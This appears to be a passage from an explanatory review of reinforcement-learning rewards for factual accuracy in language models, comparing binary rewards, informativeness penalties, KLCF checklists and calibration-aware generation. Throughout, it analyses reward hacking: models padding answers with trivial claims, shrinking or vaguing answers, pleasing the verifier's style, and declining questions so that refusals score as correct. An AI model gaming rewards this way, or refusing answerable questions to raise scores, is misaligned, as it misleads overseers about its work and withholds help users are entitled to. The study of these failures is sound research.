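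In practice, the KL penalty doesn't always keep answers informative. With β = 0.001, one model learned to give very short, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell. Raising β to 0.003 solved the problem. The paper doesn't name the model, but it was probably the 4B one, because the main experiments used 0.003 for that model and 0.001 for the 8B one. By the formula above, both values should eliminate failing answers almost completely, so the difference must arise during training, before the model reaches the ideal that the formula describes.

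The researchers also tested three variants of the reward, and each made the answers worse:

- The first gave 1 if more than half of the claims had support. This variant stayed sensitive to the style of the answer. Padding can also get an answer past the threshold, since an answer with 8 of 20 claims supported needs only five trivial claims to exceed one half.
- Another paid the share of claims that the documents didn't contradict. The model responded with correct but less relevant statements, which lowered its AlpacaEval score.
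- The third replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a rating from 0 to 10, and the model learned which styles the verifier liked.

Neither a binary score nor a check for contradictions is enough by itself. Padding stops increasing the reward only if a single error anywhere in the answer reduces the reward to zero.

Checking only for contradictions also misses many invented claims because, as Song and colleagues found, search results rarely contradict a claim outright. A made-up detail about an obscure botanist will often get a reward of 1 because no saved page mentions it. The check still greatly reduced unsupported claims, probably because long inventions tend to contradict something eventually.

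### Paying for length

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar reward without a KL penalty. An answer scores 1 only if a verifier finds support for all of its claims. A language model then rates how informative the answer is. A highly informative answer loses nothing, one with some extra information loses 0.1, and one that only just answers the question loses 0.2. Garbled or repetitive text loses another 0.2.

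A penalty of 0.2 is small compared with a reward of 1. Cutting a rich answer down to a bare one pays whenever this raises the chance of perfection by more than 20 percentage points. Both of the models they trained, Qwen3-4B and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, did write less. Multiplying the average number of claims by the share that was correct gives these counts per answer:

| Model and prompts | Correct, before | Correct, after | Incorrect, before | Incorrect, after |
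|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, biographies | 4.8 | 6.1 | 11.8 | 1.9 |
| MiMo-7B, biographies | 3.8 | 3.1 | 15.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 20.3 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 19.7 | 14.5 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

On biographies, where the models were mostly wrong, nearly all the claims they dropped were wrong. On LongFact, Qwen3-4B lost six correct claims while avoiding two incorrect ones. Requiring every claim to be correct therefore removes the most correct content on subjects where the model was already mostly right.

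Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to stop the answers from shrinking. One was a claim-count ratio, the number of claims in the answer divided by the number in the original model's answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other was an informativeness win rate, in which a judge gave the answer 1 point if it was more informative than the original model's, regardless of accuracy.

In Wang and colleagues' training curves, rewarding the ratio made answers longer late in training but led to the lowest accuracy on all three long-answer benchmarks. Rewarding the win rate hardly increased the number of claims. They suspect that the judge kept preferring the trained model's short, accurate answers because the original ones contained so many errors. If so, the judge wasn't following its instruction to ignore accuracy.

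The ratio counts all claims, so adding trivial ones should have been the safest way to raise it. If the original model made 20 claims and the new answer makes 10, adding ten trivial claims doubles the ratio from 0.5 to 1 without risking an error. The drop in accuracy suggests that the models mostly guessed instead. With longer training, they might have learned to add trivial claims.

The paper also compares its binary (all-or-nothing) reward with plain factual precision. Rewarding precision led to slightly better claim-level accuracy, but the difference was small enough that the paper reports it only in an appendix. That comparison didn't measure padding, so it doesn't contradict the AlpacaEval results for the binary reward.

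### Learning to say "I don't know"

Both projects also taught models to decline short factual questions, but they reward declining very differently. The binary reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 1 for declining. Answering can never score higher than declining, so only the KL penalty keeps the model answering. Wang and colleagues give 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right exceeds 10%.

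The first scheme worked better than its incentives suggest. The results below are for Qwen3-8B on PopQA, a set of short questions about well-known and obscure subjects. The shares of correct answers are calculated from the published error rates and accuracies.

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 71% | 8% |
| After training | 18% | 27% | 55% |

The model gave about two fewer correct answers and 44 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. It hadn't lost any knowledge either, since it got 20.6% right when told to guess, compared with 20.2% before.

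With the second scheme, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9% on TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, while its correct answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. On the harder SimpleQA, wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, and correct answers fell from 2.7% to 1.8%. The model was almost never right on SimpleQA, so declining to answer was the better choice at a threshold of 10%.

Models learn to decline to answer much faster than they learn to answer correctly. In MiMo's training, the rate of wrong answers on TriviaQA dropped steeply before step 40, and accuracy began to climb only after that. This may be because declining is a single habit that applies to every question, while correct answers require a different fact or line of reasoning each time.

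A model's habit of saying "I don't know" can depend on being told to do so. Wang and colleagues trained a model on prompts, half of which told it to say "I don't know" if a question had no answer. When they left this instruction out of the test prompts, the model recognized none of the unanswerable questions. The PopQA test for the binary reward also included such an instruction, so its results may not carry over to users who don't provide one. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers put the instruction in the system prompt, which the model receives before every conversation.

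Refusals can also raise scores for long answers. After training, 44.2% of Qwen3-4B's biographies counted as entirely correct, up from 5.0%. But the model declined about 30% of these requests, and a refusal without claims counts as correct. Perhaps only one request in seven received a real answer without errors.

### Rewarding facts from a checklist

A checklist encourages the model to include facts instead of dropping them. KLCF, the method proposed in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, builds a checklist for each training question from facts the original model can already state. The original model answers the question eight times, an extractor lists the claims, and a verifier checks them against a copy of Wikipedia. A filter then removes duplicates and unimportant facts. For the 14-billion-parameter model in the main experiments, the filter kept about 11 of 38 supported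 claims per question.

During training, another model decides whether the new answer states each listed fact correctly, contradicts it or omits it. With C, X and M for the three counts, the main part of the reward is

¼ × C/(C + X + M) + ¼ × C/(C + X) + ½ × truth

The first term measures recall of the checklist, and the second measures precision on the listed facts that the answer mentions. The truth term averages the scores that a separate model gives to all claims in the answer, listed or not. This model learned to recognize false claims from the original model's own verified and refuted statements, so scoring needs no searches and takes about 2 seconds per answer. Smaller terms reward answers that people tend to prefer and penalize those longer than 850 tokens.

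Padding can still raise the truth term, because it is an average. If an answer has 30 claims with an average truth score of 0.85, adding ten trivial claims with perfect scores would raise the reward by 0.019. Stating one more fact from a list of 11 would raise it by 0.023 through recall alone, so a model that knows the fact would gain more by stating it than by padding. In a weaker answer, with an average of 0.6, the ten trivial claims would raise the reward by 0.05, about twice as much as the listed fact.

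The researchers varied the weights of the three terms for Qwen2.5-14B. Recall in this table uses a target of K = 64 supported claims, and the win rates are against the original model:

| Weights: recall, checklist precision, truth | FActScore | LongFact precision | LongFact recall | LongFact win rate | Factory-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.8% | 68.5% | 61.4% | – | – |
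| ⅓, ⅔, 0 | 48.8% | 67.2% | 72.9% | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| ¼, ¼, ½ | 61.2% | 70.4% | 77.6% | 94.6% | 65.5% |
| 0, ⅓, ⅔ | 69.5% | 76.1% | 64.2% | 49.2% | 22.9% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 69.6% | 79.3% | 63.3% | 36.8% | 15.3% |

Rewarding truth alone produced the highest precision, but the judge liked the answers least. The paper attributes their unpopularity to excessive caution. That fits the results on a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, where recall fell from 66.1% to 36.9%, but not those on LongFact and Factory-Hard, where recall was slightly higher than before training. The answers on those two benchmarks still contained plenty of supported claims, so the judge must have disliked something else about them. A shift to general statements would explain the results on all three benchmarks. F1@64 rose on both LongFact and Factory-Hard, so it didn't reveal the problem.

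The high win rates in the middle rows also call for caution, because answers may have won partly by being longer. The judge ranked answers by factuality and comprehensiveness without adjusting for length, and responses grew from about 100 to about 700 tokens during training.

Comparisons that start from a fine-tuned version of the model show how much the checklist adds over a simple count:

| Reward | FActScore | LongFact F1@64 | LongFact win rate | Factory-Hard win rate |
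|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7% | 0.507 | – | – |
| FActScore | 57.6% | 0.504 | 29.6% | 30.2% |
| FActScore and number of claims | 53.9% | 0.685 | 70.3% | 61.5% |
| KLCF | 55.7% | 0.692 | 79.3% | 66.5% |

Most of the improvement over FActScore alone came from counting claims. Adding the checklist gave a much smaller but useful gain in win rate, of nine points on LongFact and five on Factory-Hard.

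Like the lists in MAD-Fact, these checklists give no credit for facts that the model-written answers never mention. The model that scores truth also makes mistakes, classifying about 83% of claims correctly in a test with equal numbers of true and false ones.

### Training without a reward

Reward hacking requires a reward, and *Only Say What You Know* largely avoids the problem by doing without one. Its method, calibration-aware generation, prepares examples for the model to imitate:

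1. The model reasons about a question and answers it.
2. VeriScore checks the claims in each step of the reasoning. A step counts as reliable if the share of supported claims reaches a threshold.
3. GPT-5 rewrites the answer so that it relies only on reliable steps, and adds nothing new.
4. The model learns to write the reasoning, the reliability labels and the revised answer.

After this, the smaller models also learn to match the word choices of a larger model trained in the same way.

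The paper justifies the threshold with a simple calculation. If a correct statement is worth u₁ and a wrong one costs u₂, the model should make a statement when its chance of being right is at least

u₂ / (u₁ + u₂)

If errors do three times as much harm as correct statements do good, a statement is worth including only if it is more than 75% likely to be true. But this treats all correct statements as equally valuable, and "Solheim was a person" passes any threshold. The rewriting rarely adds trivial claims like this, though it does remove specific but doubtful ones, so the trivial claims in the original answer make up a larger share of the new one.

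The model seems to use the labels it writes. Its answers became longer when the researchers relabelled unreliable steps as reliable, and shorter when they did the reverse. Leaving the labels out of training lowered Qwen3-14B's score on biographies from 54.7 to 48.1. Keeping the labels but training on the original answers lowered it from 54.7 to 46.5.

The paper compares the method with both the binary reward and a VeriScore reward, this time one with terms for detail and relevance. The scores are F1@K, averaged over five benchmarks:

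| Model | Original | VeriScore reward | Binary reward | Calibration-aware | With a larger teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | – |

The two rewards are within a point of each other for every model. This doesn't show that they resist padding equally well, because padding also raises F1@K.

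In the later comparison, the binary reward raised Qwen3-8B's biography score only from 39.9 to 40.1. This is surprising because in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, the same model went from 8.8 correct claims out of 30.0 to 8.6 out of 13.6 on biographies. That change would raise F1@K from about 0.31 to 0.43 at a target of K = 26, and would also raise it at any other realistic K. Different training questions, a shorter run or a different evaluator could explain the gap, but the large gains from the binary reward still need independent confirmation.

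Calibration-aware generation had an advantage in this comparison because VeriScore provided both its reliability labels and the final scores. A judge also preferred its answers to general questions in most cases, but the criteria were fluency, coherence and accuracy, none of which measures how much information an answer contains.

### What three small edits are worth

The table compares the designs by showing how each edit changes the expected reward for an answer with ten claims. Nine claims are certain to pass, and one has a 40% chance. The original model made 20 claims, and the doubtful claim isn't on KLCF's checklist. The table assumes that truth scores equal the chance of being right, and it omits KL penalties and KLCF's smaller terms.

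| Reward | True trivial claim added | True irrelevant claim added | Doubtful claim deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual precision | +0.005 | +0.005 | +0.06 |
| Binary reward | 0 | 0 | +0.6 |
| KLCF | +0.003 | +0.003 | +0.03 |
| All claims supported, plus claim-count ratio | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.6 − 0.05 |
| All claims supported, plus win rate | 0, unless it sways the judge | 0, unless it sways the judge | +0.6, unless it sways the judge |
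| Calibration-aware generation | no reward | no reward | no reward, but examples omit or soften such claims |

For the claim-count ratio, the table gives both parts equal weight. The irrelevant claim might also lower a KLCF answer's reward through its human-preference term. The all-or-nothing rewards remove the gain from padding but make deleting a doubtful claim ten times as valuable as under factual precision. In an answer with several other errors, the same deletion would barely raise the reward, because the answer would probably still fail.

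KLCF can still discourage a model from stating a doubtful fact, even when that fact is on the checklist. Suppose the checklist has 11 facts, the nine certain claims cover five of them, and the doubtful claim concerns a sixth. Adding the doubtful claim can raise recall but can also lower the other two terms, so it increases the expected reward only if the model is at least 80% sure of the claim.

Replacing a doubtful claim with a vague one can earn more reward than deleting it. Karen Holt's biographer could replace her birth year with "born in the 20th century". Under the binary reward, this gains 0.6, the same as deleting the date. Under the claim-count ratio, it gains more than deletion because the number of claims stays the same. KLCF would give no recall credit for the missing year if the year was on its list. With the binary reward, only the KL penalty discourages the replacement, and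 only if the original model preferred to name the year.
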